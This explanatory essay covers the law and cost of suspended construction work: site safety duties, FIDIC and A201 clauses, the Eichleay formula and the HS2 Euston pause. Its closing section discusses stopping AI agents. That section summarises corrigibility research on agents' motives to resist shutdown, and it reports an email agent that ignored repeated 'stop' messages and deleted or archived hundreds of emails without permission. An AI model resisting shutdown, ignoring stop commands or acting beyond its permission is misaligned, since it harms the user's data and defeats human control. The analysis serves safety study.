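| Protect projecting reinforcing bars | Heavy rust eats into the steel and spoils its grip on the concrete; an upright bar can impale someone who falls on it | Coating or wrapping the bars and capping their ends |
| Cover openings | Loose boards blow away, or people move them and forget to put them back | Fixing the covers down and marking them |
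| Isolate gas, water and power | On an empty site a leak or an electrical fault can go unnoticed for days | Separating the circuits for pumps, lights and alarms before switching off the rest |
| Store materials | Damp ruins cement, and a heavy stack beside the hole pushes on the retaining wall | Moving and covering them |
| Fence the site | A deep hole attracts children and may have water at the bottom | Often a stronger fence, since staff no longer watch the gate |
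| Record the condition | Without a record nobody can tell old cracks from new ones | A survey with photographs, water levels and the positions of the walls and houses |

A metre-high stack of stored reinforcing bars can load the ground with about five tonnes per square metre, as much as another two and a half metres of soil. Regulation 22 requires the contractor to prevent materials or equipment from overloading the ground next to an excavation. Materials should not be stored on the props either, because regulation 19 allows people to use a temporary support only for the purpose it was designed for.

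Making a site safe can require leaving some equipment switched on or unlocked. Cutting the power to the whole site, for example, would stop the pumps. The operator of a tower crane should leave its arm free to swing with the wind, because a gale can overturn the crane if the arm is locked broadside to it.

### Inspections and the person on call

While people are working in a supported excavation, British law (regulation 22) requires a competent person to inspect it at the start of each shift, after any event likely to have affected its strength, and after any material falls or shifts by accident. An inspector who is not satisfied must say so before the shift ends and deliver a written report within 24 hours. The contractor keeps the report on site until the job is complete and for three months afterwards.

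However, these inspections are required only if people work in the excavation. If nobody does, regulation 22 sets no timetable, although the duty to take all practicable steps against a collapse remains. The law is therefore least specific when the fewest people are around to notice a problem. The contractor's engineer has to set a timetable, for instance daily visits for the first fortnight and weekly ones after that, with extra visits after heavy rain. The engineer should also say how far a wall or a house may move before somebody has to act, and visitors should report new cracks as well as record them.

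Somebody must also be on call. A201 makes the contractor's superintendent, or someone else the contractor names, responsible for preventing accidents, on the assumption that this person is at the site. The FIDIC form requires the contractor's representative to be based at the site while the works are going on. Once work is suspended, the superintendent or representative has probably moved to another job. The fence therefore needs a telephone number on it, and whoever answers needs the authority to hire a pump at any hour.

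In an emergency that threatens people or property, section 10.4 of A201 requires the contractor to act at its own discretion to prevent damage. The contractor can claim the extra cost afterwards, whereas for most other claims it must give notice before doing the work.

### Whether the contractor may pour the floor

Pouring Monday's concrete would both protect the works and advance them. Clause 8.9 of the FIDIC form requires the contractor to protect the works and forbids it to advance them, but gives no test for whether a step that does both is allowed. If the contractor pours without asking, the owner may refuse to pay for work done in breach of the order. If it doesn't pour and the walls move, the owner may blame the contractor for failing to protect the works.

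The engineer can resolve this over the weekend. Clause 8.9 lets the engineer suspend part of the works, so the order can cover everything except the lowest floor. Clause 7.6 also lets the engineer instruct any remedial work urgently required for the safety of the works, which the contractor must then start at once. The contractor normally bears the cost of this remedial work, but not to the extent that an act of the owner made it necessary. An owner that stopped the job partway through the excavation would find it hard to deny that the stoppage made the work necessary.

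Under A201, the contractor would find it hard to call the pour an emergency, because the floor was in the programme weeks ago and will still be useful on Wednesday. The contractor should instead ask the owner to leave the floor out of the suspension order, which section 14.3 also permits. A failed pump with water rising around the props would certainly be an emergency.

Public authorities that stop unsafe sites also have rules for making them safe. The NYC Department of Buildings' *Stop Work Order* guidance says that a partial order bars certain work or work in a certain area, while a full order bars all work except "remedial work required to make the site safe". When the department stops a job, a coordinator contacts the project's executive or construction manager and explains the steps needed to correct the hazard. City law also allows the order to require any work the commissioner thinks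 necessary to remove the danger, and to require everyone to leave the building.

The penalty for working in violation of a stop-work order is $6,000 the first time and $12,000 each time after that, and inspectors make surprise visits to stopped sites. Work that removes a hazard is exempt from these penalties only if an order of the commissioner has authorized it. A contractor that pours a floor without such an order may still have to pay, even if it explains to the inspector afterwards that the work was for safety. The city will lift the stop-work order only after the contractor has corrected the unsafe conditions, passed another inspection and paid any penalties.

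Requiring permission makes sense because nearly every construction task makes something safer. A roof keeps rain off the floors, and a staircase is safer than a ladder. A contractor that wanted to keep working could describe most of its planned work as making the site safe, and might believe it. Asking first causes delay, which matters less if the department's coordinator answers quickly. A rule like section 10.4 of A201 also seems necessary for dangers that cannot wait for an answer.

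### Damage discovered at the restart

When the engineer tells the contractor to resume, clause 8.13 of the FIDIC form requires them to examine the suspended works together. The engineer records any deterioration, loss, damage or defect that occurred during the suspension and gives the contractor the record. The contractor must then promptly make everything good.

The clause requires no matching inspection on the day the work stops. This seems an oversight, since an engineer who first inspects a cracked wall in October can't know whether the crack was there in June. The contractor has the most to lose from a dispute over when the crack appeared, and should invite the engineer to walk round the site before everyone leaves. Surveying the old houses at the same time will help if a neighbour later complains about a crack.

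Under clause 8.10, the owner pays for repairs unless the damage resulted from the contractor's bad work or failure to protect the site. For example, the owner pays to replace reinforcing bars that rust too badly to use even though the contractor wrapped them properly, but the contractor pays if it left them bare.

It is harder to decide who should pay for the stolen cable. The contractor hired a good guard, so it did not fail to protect the site, and it can argue that new cable is a cost of resuming work under clause 8.10. The owner can reply that theft is not on clause 17's list of exceptions, so the contractor must replace the cable at its own expense. The contractor could answer that the suspension was an act of the owner's side, which is on the list, but it would have to show that the theft happened because the site was idle. Neither clause specifies which one prevails, so a sentence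 in the contract's special provisions would prevent much legal argument.

### Insurance that stops with the work

Builder's-risk insurance covers physical damage to a building during construction. Insurers generally price it on the assumption that people are working on the site and that the project has an expected completion date. Many policies therefore restrict or end cover if work stops for longer than a stated period, often a month or two. An owner who orders work to stop can lose the insurance at a time when fire, theft and flooding are harder to spot.

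Under A201 the owner normally buys this insurance. An owner that learns the cover has ended, or is about to end, must tell the contractor within three business days. The contractor may then stop work until somebody replaces the cover. That right does not help if work has already stopped, but the contractor can also buy replacement cover and charge the owner, and the owner gives up any claim against the contractor for losses that the old policy would have covered.

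The three days start only when the owner becomes aware of the problem, and an owner busy looking for a new lender may not think to reread its insurance policy. Calling the insurer belongs on Friday's list, along with the pumps. The insurer may agree to continue the cover if the contractor keeps a guard and an inspection log, both of which the site needs anyway.

### Suspensions that last for years

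Measures that keep a site safe for a month may not last a year. Wrapping tears, fences lean, and the engineer who knows why the third prop is thicker than the others may take another job. If the owner has no prospect of new money, the safest course for the basement may be to fill it in again, or to flood it in a controlled way so that the water presses back on the walls. Neither would make sense if the site were due to reopen in three weeks, so the contractor needs some idea of how long the stop will last, although Clause 8.9 does not require the engineer to estimate this.

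Nuclear power stations are the extreme case. Work on the second reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee stopped in 1985 and resumed in 2007, and the reactor entered commercial service in 2016. Under its 1987 policy statement on deferred plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects an owner that keeps its construction permit to keep preserving and maintaining the equipment, retain the quality records, and notify it before construction resumes. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance on delayed nuclear projects (TECDOC-1110, 1999) also covers keeping experienced staff and preserving the project's data.

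A reactor's owner needs records to prove that each safety-related part is sound. If the papers showing how a valve was made and stored are missing, the owner may have to retest or replace it, even if it is rust-free after twenty years in a dry store. Records also matter, on a smaller scale, for an ordinary basement. Once concrete covers the reinforcing bars, nobody can easily check them, so photographs taken before the pour may be the best evidence of what is inside.

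### How the duty ends

When a contractor drops a suspended part of the works under clause 8.12 of the FIDIC form, after at least 112 days, its duty to protect that part ends immediately. The clause provides no handover period and does not specify who takes over the pumps. To avoid serious damage and a lawsuit from the neighbours, the contractor would be wise to warn the owner well before sending the notice and to show the owner's staff how everything works. In Britain, the contractor would still have statutory duties for as long as it controlled the site.

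A contractor whose own fault led to the suspension cannot use clause 8.12, so the clause gives it no date after which it may stop guarding the works. This is harsh on a contractor that corrected the fault long ago, but it prevents a careless builder from leaving its own dangerous work to somebody else.

If either side ends the contract, care of the works passes to the owner on the date of termination, but some protective work may still be necessary. After the owner terminates for convenience, the contractor must stop all work except what the engineer instructs to protect life or property or for the safety of the works, and it is paid its costs plus profit for that work. It must then remove its remaining equipment, "except as necessary for safety", so the props can stay in place. Under A201, a contractor terminated for convenience must take any steps necessary to protect and preserve the work,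 whether or not the owner has asked for them.

One FIDIC rule can hinder safety work. An owner that terminates for convenience may not carry out any of the works, or hire anyone else to, until it has paid the contractor what it owes. The rule is presumably meant to stop owners from replacing a builder with a cheaper one. Read literally, though, it could prevent an owner with no money from bringing in another firm to cast the basement floor. The owner would have to get the engineer to instruct the departing contractor to cast it as safety work, and the contractor may be reluctant to do more work for an owner that already owes it money.

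### Guarding a site without pay

Contractors object most to these duties when they are not paid for them. In Principle reports that Polish owners using the FIDIC form, particularly public bodies, often delete the contractor's right to recover its costs. The contractor may then have to guard the site and keep people and machines ready for up to 112 days at its own expense, during a suspension it did not cause and cannot end. In 2013 the Warsaw Regional Court accepted a contract that gave the contractor more time for a delay but no money. In Principle says the same reasoning will probably apply to suspensions, unless the owner caused the loss intentionally.

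Keeping the payment clause does not always help. The basement's owner stopped work because its lender had withdrawn, so its promise to pay for pumps and props may be worth very little. In effect, the contractor is lending the owner the money for them. The owner also has less reason to hurry, because the site is being guarded.

If a contractor in a payment dispute switches off the pumps on Friday night, the damage may fall on the families next door, who have no part in the dispute. The contractor knows how the props work and already has its equipment there. A replacement would need days just to understand the site, and for at least that long nobody but the original contractor can realistically keep it safe.

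An unpaid contractor may suspend work under clause 16.1 of the FIDIC form, but it must still guard the site and take care of the works. The British statutory right to suspend for non-payment is wider, and may well let a contractor suspend a contractual duty to keep watch. But the safety regulations are not contractual obligations, so an unpaid British contractor that stops building must still keep the walls from collapsing.

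It seems right that the duty to prevent harm should not depend on payment. But the duty also needs funding, because a contractor that goes bankrupt stops running the pumps. The FIDIC form requires the contractor to provide a performance security, a guarantee the owner can call on if the contractor defaults. The owner has to provide only reasonable evidence of its financial arrangements. For a deep excavation in a town, it would be sensible to require the owner to set aside enough money at the start for several months of pumps, props and guards, and to let whoever is looking after the site draw on it. Otherwise the last resort is a public authority. In England, a local council can make a dangerous structure safe in an emergency and try to recover the cost from the owner, but it may fail if the owner has run out of money.

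## Pay for standby and remobilization

Guards, pumps and props are only part of the cost of a suspension. The contractor may also be paying idle crews and renting machines that nobody is using, and it will later have to bring back whatever it sent away. Its head office still costs about as much to run as before.

### What a contractor can claim for

*Suspend Work "…Remain on Standby…"*, a paper by the American construction claims consultant Zack, lists the usual costs of a suspension. Labour and equipment stand idle, and the interruption may make crews less productive. Materials and wages may cost more by the time work resumes, and a job planned for September may have to be done in January. The contractor has to keep the site office and its managers for longer. The bonds that many contracts require, which guarantee that the contractor will do the work and pay its suppliers, can also cost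 more.

The contractor must prove each item separately. To recover a rise in the price of steel, it must show that the suspension made it buy the steel later and that the price rose in between. To recover the extra cost of winter work, it must show that it would otherwise have finished that work before winter. It may be able to claim these costs even if the project finishes on time. To recover site office and head office costs, however, it must normally show that the suspension delayed completion. If the stopped work had a month to spare in the programme, a three-week suspension would not delay completion and so would add nothing to these office costs.

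A contractor can lose a claim for standby wages if its records are poor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *ASBCA Provides Guidance on Establishing Contractor Standby and Replacement Work Sufficiency* describes a Navy renovation job that stopped for about 200 days. The electrical subcontractor claimed $21,753 for keeping an electrician and a supervisor waiting. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals awarded none of it, because the figure was a civil engineer's estimate and there were no payroll records or other direct evidence that either person had stood by. The board did award the subcontractor's full $34,795 claim for head-office costs, for which it accepts a formula.

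### Sending equipment away and bringing it back

Demobilization means taking people and equipment off the site, and remobilization means bringing them back. Taking down a tower crane requires a crew, lorries and often a closed road, and putting it back up requires the same again, plus an inspection. Workers who left may have found other jobs, and their replacements need training on the site's hazards. A subcontractor may have filled its calendar and may ask for more money to return.

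Leaving everything in place also costs money. Suppose an idle crane costs $1,500 a day, and removing it and bringing it back would cost $60,000. Sending it away saves money if the stop lasts more than 40 days. If nobody knows how long the stop will last, a sensible plan is to keep the crane for 40 days and then send it away. The contractor will then spend at most $120,000, twice the cost of sending the crane away on the first day.

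The contractor has a duty to mitigate, which means taking reasonable steps to limit its losses. It cannot leave a crane idle for a year and charge the owner for it. But the duty does not require the contractor to guess the length of the stop correctly, so an owner should not be able to refuse to pay for 40 days of crane hire merely because the stop turned out to last 90. The FIDIC form has much the same effect because its definition of "Cost" covers only spending that the contractor reasonably incurred.

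The owner can make mitigation easier by writing a more detailed order. Zack recommends that a suspension order include the same details as a federal stop-work order, plus instructions for deliveries in transit. He also recommends a written order to return to work, which most suspension clauses do not mention, because the two documents establish the dates for any later claim. If the owner gives the order orally, the contractor should ask for it in writing the same day.

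### Head-office costs and the Eichleay formula

Home-office overhead is the cost of running the company as a whole. Judge Michel's examples in *Interstate General Government Contractors, Inc. v. Togo West* (1993) are accounting, payroll, general insurance, senior managers' salaries, heating, electricity, taxes and depreciation. The finance director may work on six projects in a morning, and no invoice shows each project's share of the rent.

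Contractors recover these costs by including an allowance in the price of every job, so the money comes in as they bill for work. When a job stops, its billings stop or shrink, but the rent is still due. Lawyers call the overhead that the job would have covered "unabsorbed."

In 1960 the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals adopted a way to estimate it in a case brought by the Eichleay Corporation. Suppose a contract takes 600 days to perform, including a suspension of 94 days. The contractor bills $12 million for it, while the whole company bills $60 million over the same period and spends $6 million on overhead. The Eichleay formula has three steps:

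1. Divide the contract's billings by the company's total billings, and multiply by the company's overhead for the period. Here $12 million is a fifth of $60 million, so the contract's share of the overhead is $1.2 million.
2. Divide that share by the number of days the contract took to perform, including the delay. This gives $2,000 a day.
3. Multiply the daily rate by the number of days of delay for which the owner must pay. For all 94 days, the result is $188,000.

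The formula spreads overhead evenly over time and in proportion to billings, although overhead in a real office doesn't quite follow either pattern. Even so, in *Melka Marine, Inc. v. United States*, Michel (1999) described it as the only method his court, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, had approved for calculating unabsorbed home-office overhead. That court hears appeals in federal contract disputes.

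### The conditions for using the formula

The calculation is quick, but a federal contractor must first show that it is entitled to use it. The main conditions are that the delay had no known end, that the contractor had to stay ready to resume at once, and that it could not practically find other work to replace the lost work. The courts call this kind of waiting "standby".

In the *Interstate* case, the company was to repair and replace heating and air-conditioning pipes in an army barracks in Georgia. A bid protest delayed the order to start by 136 days. The company moved most of its workers to other jobs, let two labourers go and gave the superintendent other duties. It claimed $24,749.11 for overhead. The appeals board rejected the claim because nobody had stood idle.

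Michel held that the board had used the wrong test and should have asked whether work on the contract had stopped for an uncertain time while the contractor had to stay ready. He also pointed out that a test based on idle workers would penalize a contractor for saving money by giving them other work.

The company still lost, because it had finished 13 days before the date that would have applied without the protest, and its price already covered overhead up to that date. To recover more, it had to prove that it had planned from the outset to finish early, had been able to do so, and would have finished earlier still without the delay. But the vice-president said he had put more people on the job than he expected when he first estimated it, which suggested that the early finish was a response to the delay.

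Ten years later, Michel (2003), in *P.J. Dick Incorporated v. Anthony J. Principi*, put the tests in order. The contractor must first show that the government caused the delay, that nothing else was delaying the work at the same time, and that the delay led to additional overhead, usually by pushing back completion. It must then show that it was on standby. A written order that stops all the work indefinitely and tells the contractor to stay ready is enough to show this. Without one, the contractor must prove that the delay was substantial and had no known end, that most of the work had stopped, and that it had to be able to return immediately and at full speed, which normally means keeping at least some workers and equipment on or near the site.

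The government must then produce evidence that the contractor could practically have taken on replacement work. If the government does, the contractor has to persuade the court that it could not have found enough of it.

P.J. Dick, which was building an extension to a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, failed to prove that it had been on standby. The government had issued more than 400 change orders, and the company finished 260 days after the original completion date. In one delay period it billed $687,464, less than half the $1,460,993 it had billed the month before. Michel said the right comparison was with what the company would have billed in the same period without the delay, and the company had offered no evidence of that amount. It was not on standby because it was still doing substantial work.

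It still won its overhead, because the two sides had agreed daily rates for site and head-office overhead, to apply to any day for which the government owed compensation under the suspension clause. The court held that this agreement removed the need to prove standby separately. The appeals board had allowed 65 such days, but the court sent part of the delay calculation back to be redone.

### Waiting indefinitely or until a fixed date

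A dredging contract on the Potomac River shows how much the wording of an order matters. In October 1994 the US Navy hired Melka Marine to dredge, build a breakwater and make repairs near Washington. The dredging and the breakwater needed a permit, which the Navy had not obtained. Melka brought all its equipment to the site in November and later claimed overhead for about four and a half months. Michel divided those months into four periods.

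| Period | What happened | Was Melka on standby? |
|---|---|---|
| 16–29 November 1994 | Melka changed the order of its work and began the repairs | No, because the Navy had not stopped all the work |
| 29 November 1994 to 4 January 1995 | The Navy suspended the dredging and breakwater, but Melka continued with repairs | No, because it was still doing a significant part of the contract |
| 4 January to 2 February 1995 | Melka had substantially finished the repairs and was waiting for the permit | Yes, as the Navy conceded |
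| 2 February to 30 March 1995 | Melka knew it could not start dredging before 15 October | No, because it had a fixed date and could use its equipment elsewhere |

Melka could therefore claim overhead for at most 29 days. Even that claim was in doubt, because Melka had done two other dredging jobs, one from 4 to 18 January and the other from 20 January to the end of March. The lower court thought those jobs defeated the claim. Michel disagreed, because a healthy company works on several contracts at once and should not have to stop bidding to be paid. The lower court then had to decide whether the jobs had replaced the Navy's work, and whether they brought in enough to cover the same overhead. Melka argued that they were small jobs it had merely moved forward in its schedule. This argument has some merit, since bringing a job forward can leave a gap later.

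When the Navy told Melka in February that dredging would start in October, it gave up the chance to call the company back in April, and Melka could plan for eight months of other work. An owner that wants the contractor back at a day's notice rules out such plans and should expect to pay for that. An owner can also leave the return date open but allow time to remobilize. In an earlier case, the court held that a contractor with three months to reassemble its workforce was not on standby.

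A start date is of little use to a contractor if the owner keeps changing it. On the Navy renovation job described by Davis Wright Tremaine, the Navy never told the contractor to stand by, but it repeatedly postponed the start at short notice until 200 days had passed. The contractor also risked damages for finishing late, so the board found it reasonable for the contractor to keep people ready. The Navy showed that there had been some replacement work but not that there had been enough, and its short notices had made other work harder to accept.

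The federal rule seems too hard on a contractor released when other work is scarce. A dredging company may find no other work in winter, and it owes rent whether or not it knows the restart date. Courts answer that the government did not cause the slump. But the contractor would have been earning money from the government's job if the government had not stopped it, and a fixed restart date does not change that. It would be fairer to treat the date as strong evidence that the contractor could have found other work, and to let the contractor prove otherwise.

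The FIDIC form has no standby test. The contractor must resume "as soon as practicable" after the engineer tells it to proceed, which allows some time to remobilize, and its recoverable costs expressly include overheads, on or off the site. The contractor must still show that the suspension caused the costs and that they were reasonable, so a company that took other work during the suspension would have trouble recovering the same overhead twice.

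### One suspension under three contracts

The contractor in the worked example had overhead of $2,000 a day. Suppose that during the 94-day suspension it also spent $5,000 a day on the site, for protection, the site office, and the equipment and people it could not sensibly send away. Restarting cost another $120,000. The contractor spent $470,000 on the site, $188,000 on overhead and $120,000 on the restart, for a total of $778,000.

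| Contract | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Suspension of Work clause, with 10 unreasonable days | 10 × ($5,000 + $2,000), with no profit | $70,000, and possibly some restart costs |
| FIDIC, with 5% profit | $778,000 × 1.05 | $816,900 |
| A201, with 10% profit and overhead included | $778,000 × 1.10 | $855,800 |
| A201, with 10% profit and overhead excluded | $590,000 × 1.10 | $649,000 |

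Ten payable days out of 94 is plausible, since Gideon recovered for ten out of 114. Even the $70,000 is uncertain, because $20,000 of it is overhead, which the contractor recovers only if it was on standby. If the government had fixed a restart date at the outset, it would owe only $50,000 for those ten days.

The two sides would probably also argue about the cost of restarting. The government could say that the contractor would have had to restart even after a reasonable stop of 84 days, so the ten extra days did not cause that cost. The contractor might answer that it sent its crane away only because the stop went on too long, and claim for the crane. If the contractor recovered the whole $120,000, the payment would rise to $190,000, still less than a quarter of what it would receive under FIDIC.

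The FIDIC figure uses the form's default profit of 5%. A201 sets no rate, so the 10% is an assumption. A contractor that agreed to 5% under A201 would get the same $816,900 as under FIDIC.

The larger uncertainty under A201 concerns overhead. In section 15.1.7 the owner and contractor give up claims against each other for consequential damages, including the contractor's principal office expenses. An owner would argue that this rules out the $188,000 and the profit on it. The contractor could reply that it is asking for the price adjustment in section 14.3, not for damages. With $206,800 at stake in this example, it would be worth adding a sentence to the contract to settle the point.

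### Whether the formula pays too much

Critics of the Eichleay formula can argue that the additional $188,000 pays the company in the example twice for the same overhead. The company spent $6 million on overhead, and it might have spent the same if the job had never stopped. It also eventually billed the full $12 million, including the allowance for overhead in its price.

But the contractor set its price for a job lasting 506 days, and the job took 600. For the extra 94 days, it had to keep its office open without income from this contract. It would have lost nothing if other work had filled the gap, which is why the courts ask about replacement work. The decision in *Interstate* also addresses the criticism, because a contractor that finishes within the agreed period normally gets nothing.

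Another problem is that dividing overhead in proportion to billings can overpay a contractor whose suspended job includes expensive purchases. Suppose half of the $12 million was for machinery that the contractor bought from a manufacturer and passed on with little work by its head office. Leaving the machinery out of both the contract's billings and the company's reduces the daily rate from $2,000 to about $1,100.

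The formula can also underpay. Dividing the $1.2 million by the 506 days originally planned gives about $2,370 a day, or $223,000 for the whole suspension. The formula gives $35,000 less because it adds the delay to the number of days, which lowers the daily rate.

In a 1992 case, *C.B.C. Enterprises*, the Federal Circuit called a daily overhead rate of this kind an "extraordinary remedy" and said that adding a fixed percentage to the contractor's direct costs was usually more precise. That makes sense when the owner orders extra work, because the percentage can be applied to the new direct costs. During a suspension there may be almost no new direct costs, so the percentage would yield too little to cover overhead such as rent.

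Judges have disagreed about how strictly to apply the Eichleay formula. In *Nicon, Inc. v. United States*, a contractor waited for months before the government cancelled its contract, and no work was done. The other judges said the contractor could try to prove its unabsorbed overhead, but not by using the formula. Judge Newman would have allowed the formula, adapted if necessary. She regarded it as a simple way to divide up costs and thought the courts were turning it into a legal entitlement with rigid limits.

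Newman is more convincing about what the formula is for. A rough estimate of a real loss seems preferable to a long trial over which project used which office resources. The standby conditions also make overpayment less likely than it would be under the formula alone, as Melka and P.J. Dick found. P.J. Dick and the government agreed on a daily overhead rate during their lawsuit. An owner and contractor could avoid most of the trouble by agreeing on one when they sign the contract, though they would still have to count the days.

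### The pause at Euston

These sums are small beside those at Euston, the planned London terminus of High Speed Two, a new railway between London and Birmingham. In March 2023 the British government announced that it would pause new construction there for two years. Inflation had squeezed the transport budget, and the station's estimated cost had reached £4.8 billion against a budget of £2.6 billion, both in 2019 prices.

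*High Speed Two* (2023), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, put spending on the station at £548 million by the end of 2022. Land and preparatory works had cost another £1.5 billion. The pause would reduce spending in the short term but could increase the final cost. Suppliers would have to move their staff off the project and back again, the government would have to change contracts, and somebody would have to manage the site for longer. Stopping more of the work could make it more expensive to finish. Neither the Department for Transport nor HS2 Ltd, the public company building the railway, knew how the pause would affect the opening date.

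The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded in July 2023 that the department did not know what the pause would cost, though Estates Gazette's *Delays to HS2 Euston terminus cost extra £200m* reports that the committee expected £200 million in upfront costs. According to Transport Network, the MPs also said that the site still needed work to make it safe. The committee asked for an interim report within three months on the costs of the pause, including settlements with contractors, and on how many suppliers had found other work on the railway.

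The government refused. In its formal reply, *HS2 Euston*, the Department for Transport said it had considered the projected costs but could not have afforded to continue in any case. It promised to send the committee details of the settlements and of suppliers' other work once it had them. Being unable to afford to continue is a poor reason for not reporting sooner, because an owner that has to stop can still choose what to finish first and what to send away, and it needs cost figures to choose well.

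HS2 Ltd made some of these choices. It demobilized the site in stages and continued a few works already under way that the department called "no regrets" assets, including a replacement electricity substation for the London Underground. Announcing a two-year pause also gave suppliers a reason to look for other work instead of waiting, although nobody had promised them a restart date.

Three years later, the station was still at an early stage of design. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) reports that HS2 Ltd had spent about £3.8 billion at Euston by the end of March 2026, including land and the tunnels leading to the station. The department expects to need another £4.1 billion of public money, bringing the total to around £8 billion before any private finance. This total has a much wider scope than the £4.8 billion estimate from 2023, so the difference between them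 is not the cost of the pause. In April 2026 the department set up a separate company to direct the work at Euston. It plans to complete the detailed designs by the end of 2031 and expects trains to start running from the station between May 2040 and December 2043.

These figures do not separate the cost of stopping from the costs of inflation and redesign. In June 2025 the government told Parliament that it had written off more than £250 million on two failed station designs, according to a record published by Westminster Brief. That is more than the £200 million reported for the pause. The pause also had a benefit. In 2023 the organizations at Euston could not agree on where to put the bus station, and the design of the Network Rail station beside HS2 Ltd's kept changing. By 2026 they had agreed on a plan for the whole site. If construction had continued in 2023, HS2 Ltd would have been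 building a station £2.2 billion over budget, and might have had to alter parts of it later to fit the Network Rail station.

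## Should a stopped AI agent halt at once or tidy up first?

HS2 Ltd had time to choose which works at Euston to continue during the pause. Someone who stops an AI agent may have only a few seconds and a rough idea of what the agent is doing, so somebody has to decide in advance what the agent may still do after the stop. It could be required to halt at once, or allowed to close whatever it has open first, much as a contractor caps the reinforcing bars before leaving a site.

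### The case for an immediate halt

People often stop an agent because it has done something they didn't want. By then they doubt its judgment, and deciding which steps count as tidying up takes judgment. Suppose the wrong price on the shopkeeper's website was the agent's own mistake. Its record of which product codes it has changed may also be wrong, and if it tried to restore them, it could spoil codes it had never touched.

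Construction owners are usually in a better position because they can trust the contractor they are stopping. An owner whose lender has withdrawn, for example, still trusts the contractor to run a pump. New York's Department of Buildings has more reason to doubt the contractor when it stops work on an unsafe site, and it wants even safety work to be authorized first. An agent, like a contractor, could justify almost any task as a safety measure. If it were told to stop moving files, it could decide that a half-moved folder is dangerous and move the rest, which would finish the job it was told to stop.

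The agent's speed makes this worse. An agent that makes a tool call every two seconds can make thirty in a one-minute grace period, and hardly anyone could check them all in that time.

Whether an agent should tidy up first depends heavily on the reason for the stop, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an abrupt halt costs the shopkeeper $200 in lost sales and apologies, all of which a sound agent could avoid by tidying up, while a faulty agent given another minute might do $5,000 of damage. Tidying up is then worth the risk only if the chance of a fault is below 4%. The chance may be about that low for a reliable agent on an ordinary day, but it is much higher once somebody has seen something odd and pressed the stop button. If the shopkeeper has merely changed her mind about the new wholesaler, the risk may be well under 4%, but the harness has no way to distinguish the two cases unless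 she gives a reason.

A halt is also easier to test than a tidy-up, because an engineer can check that no tool call follows the stop. Before testing a tidy-up, someone has to define which closing steps are proper for each kind of job.

### What the early theory required of a shutdown

In *Corrigibility* (2015), written well before AI agents could send emails, Nate Soares and colleagues described the difficulty of stopping a machine that pursues a goal. Such a machine has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal afterwards. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it despite having a reason to resist.

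They set four requirements. The system must tolerate or assist attempts to change it or shut it down, and it must not deceive or manipulate the people responsible for it. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. When it builds new subsystems, it must preserve people's ability to stop it. This last requirement matters most for unfinished work. An agent that has started a background program or given part of the job to a second agent has not fully stopped until those have stopped too.

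Soares and his colleagues then tried to remove the motive for resisting. They imagined an agent with one objective for normal work, another for shutting down, and a button that switches between them. If the agent expects to score 100 by working and 10 by shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. The proposed remedy adds a correction after a press:

score after a press = shutdown score + (expected working score − expected shutdown score)

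The correction here is 90, so both outcomes are worth 100 and the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a press of the button. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, and it may build helpers that ignore it. The paper didn't solve this problem or specify what shutting down consists of, so whoever writes the second objective could reward either switching off instantly or closing every open transaction first.

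A year later, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a different problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which is how repeated human interruptions affect machines that learn from rewards. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, someone shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors even on dry days. A safely interruptible agent ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a common learning method, already has this property, and that another method, Sarsa, needs only a small change.

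"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an interruption as a temporary change in how the agent chooses its actions. The operator replaces the agent's usual way of choosing with another one, which can lead it to a safer situation. The operator can therefore choose the steps after the stop, even though the agent's body or software carries them out.

Later work has mostly been about the agent's motives. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot unsure of what a person wants can have a reason to let that person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence of what they want. The reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain or the person makes more mistakes. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time. *Human Control* (2023),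 by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, is closer to the question of unfinished work. Its conditions for a controllable agent include acting cautiously enough that shutting it down does no harm.

Most of this theory assumes an agent that maximizes a score. A language-model agent works from instructions in plain language, and it can ignore a stop command for a simpler reason, such as a sentence missing from those instructions.

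### Summer Yue's email agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own computers and direct through a chat app. Yue asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete but added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

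Her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. By Yue's account, compaction lost her original instruction, and the agent began clearing out the inbox.

Willison (2026), a programmer, posted Yue's screenshots on his blog. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent to describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she typed "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed all the processes.

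Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly puts it at more than 200 emails. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, gives "hundreds". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's message to Yue afterwards, which also gives "hundreds" and mentions both trashing and archiving. Hundreds seems the safest figure, though it comes from a model's output and not from the mail server. Archiving only moves a message out of the inbox, and most mail services keep trashed messages for some weeks, so Yue may have been able to recover much of the mail.

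Yue couldn't stop the agent by typing a message, but killing its processes worked because that didn't depend on the model. A typed message is a request that the harness adds to the text the model reads, and the work ends only if the model responds by making no more tool calls. Some harnesses don't pass on a new message until the current series of calls is over. The screenshots don't show whether the model read "STOP OPENCLAW" and carried on, or had not yet received it.

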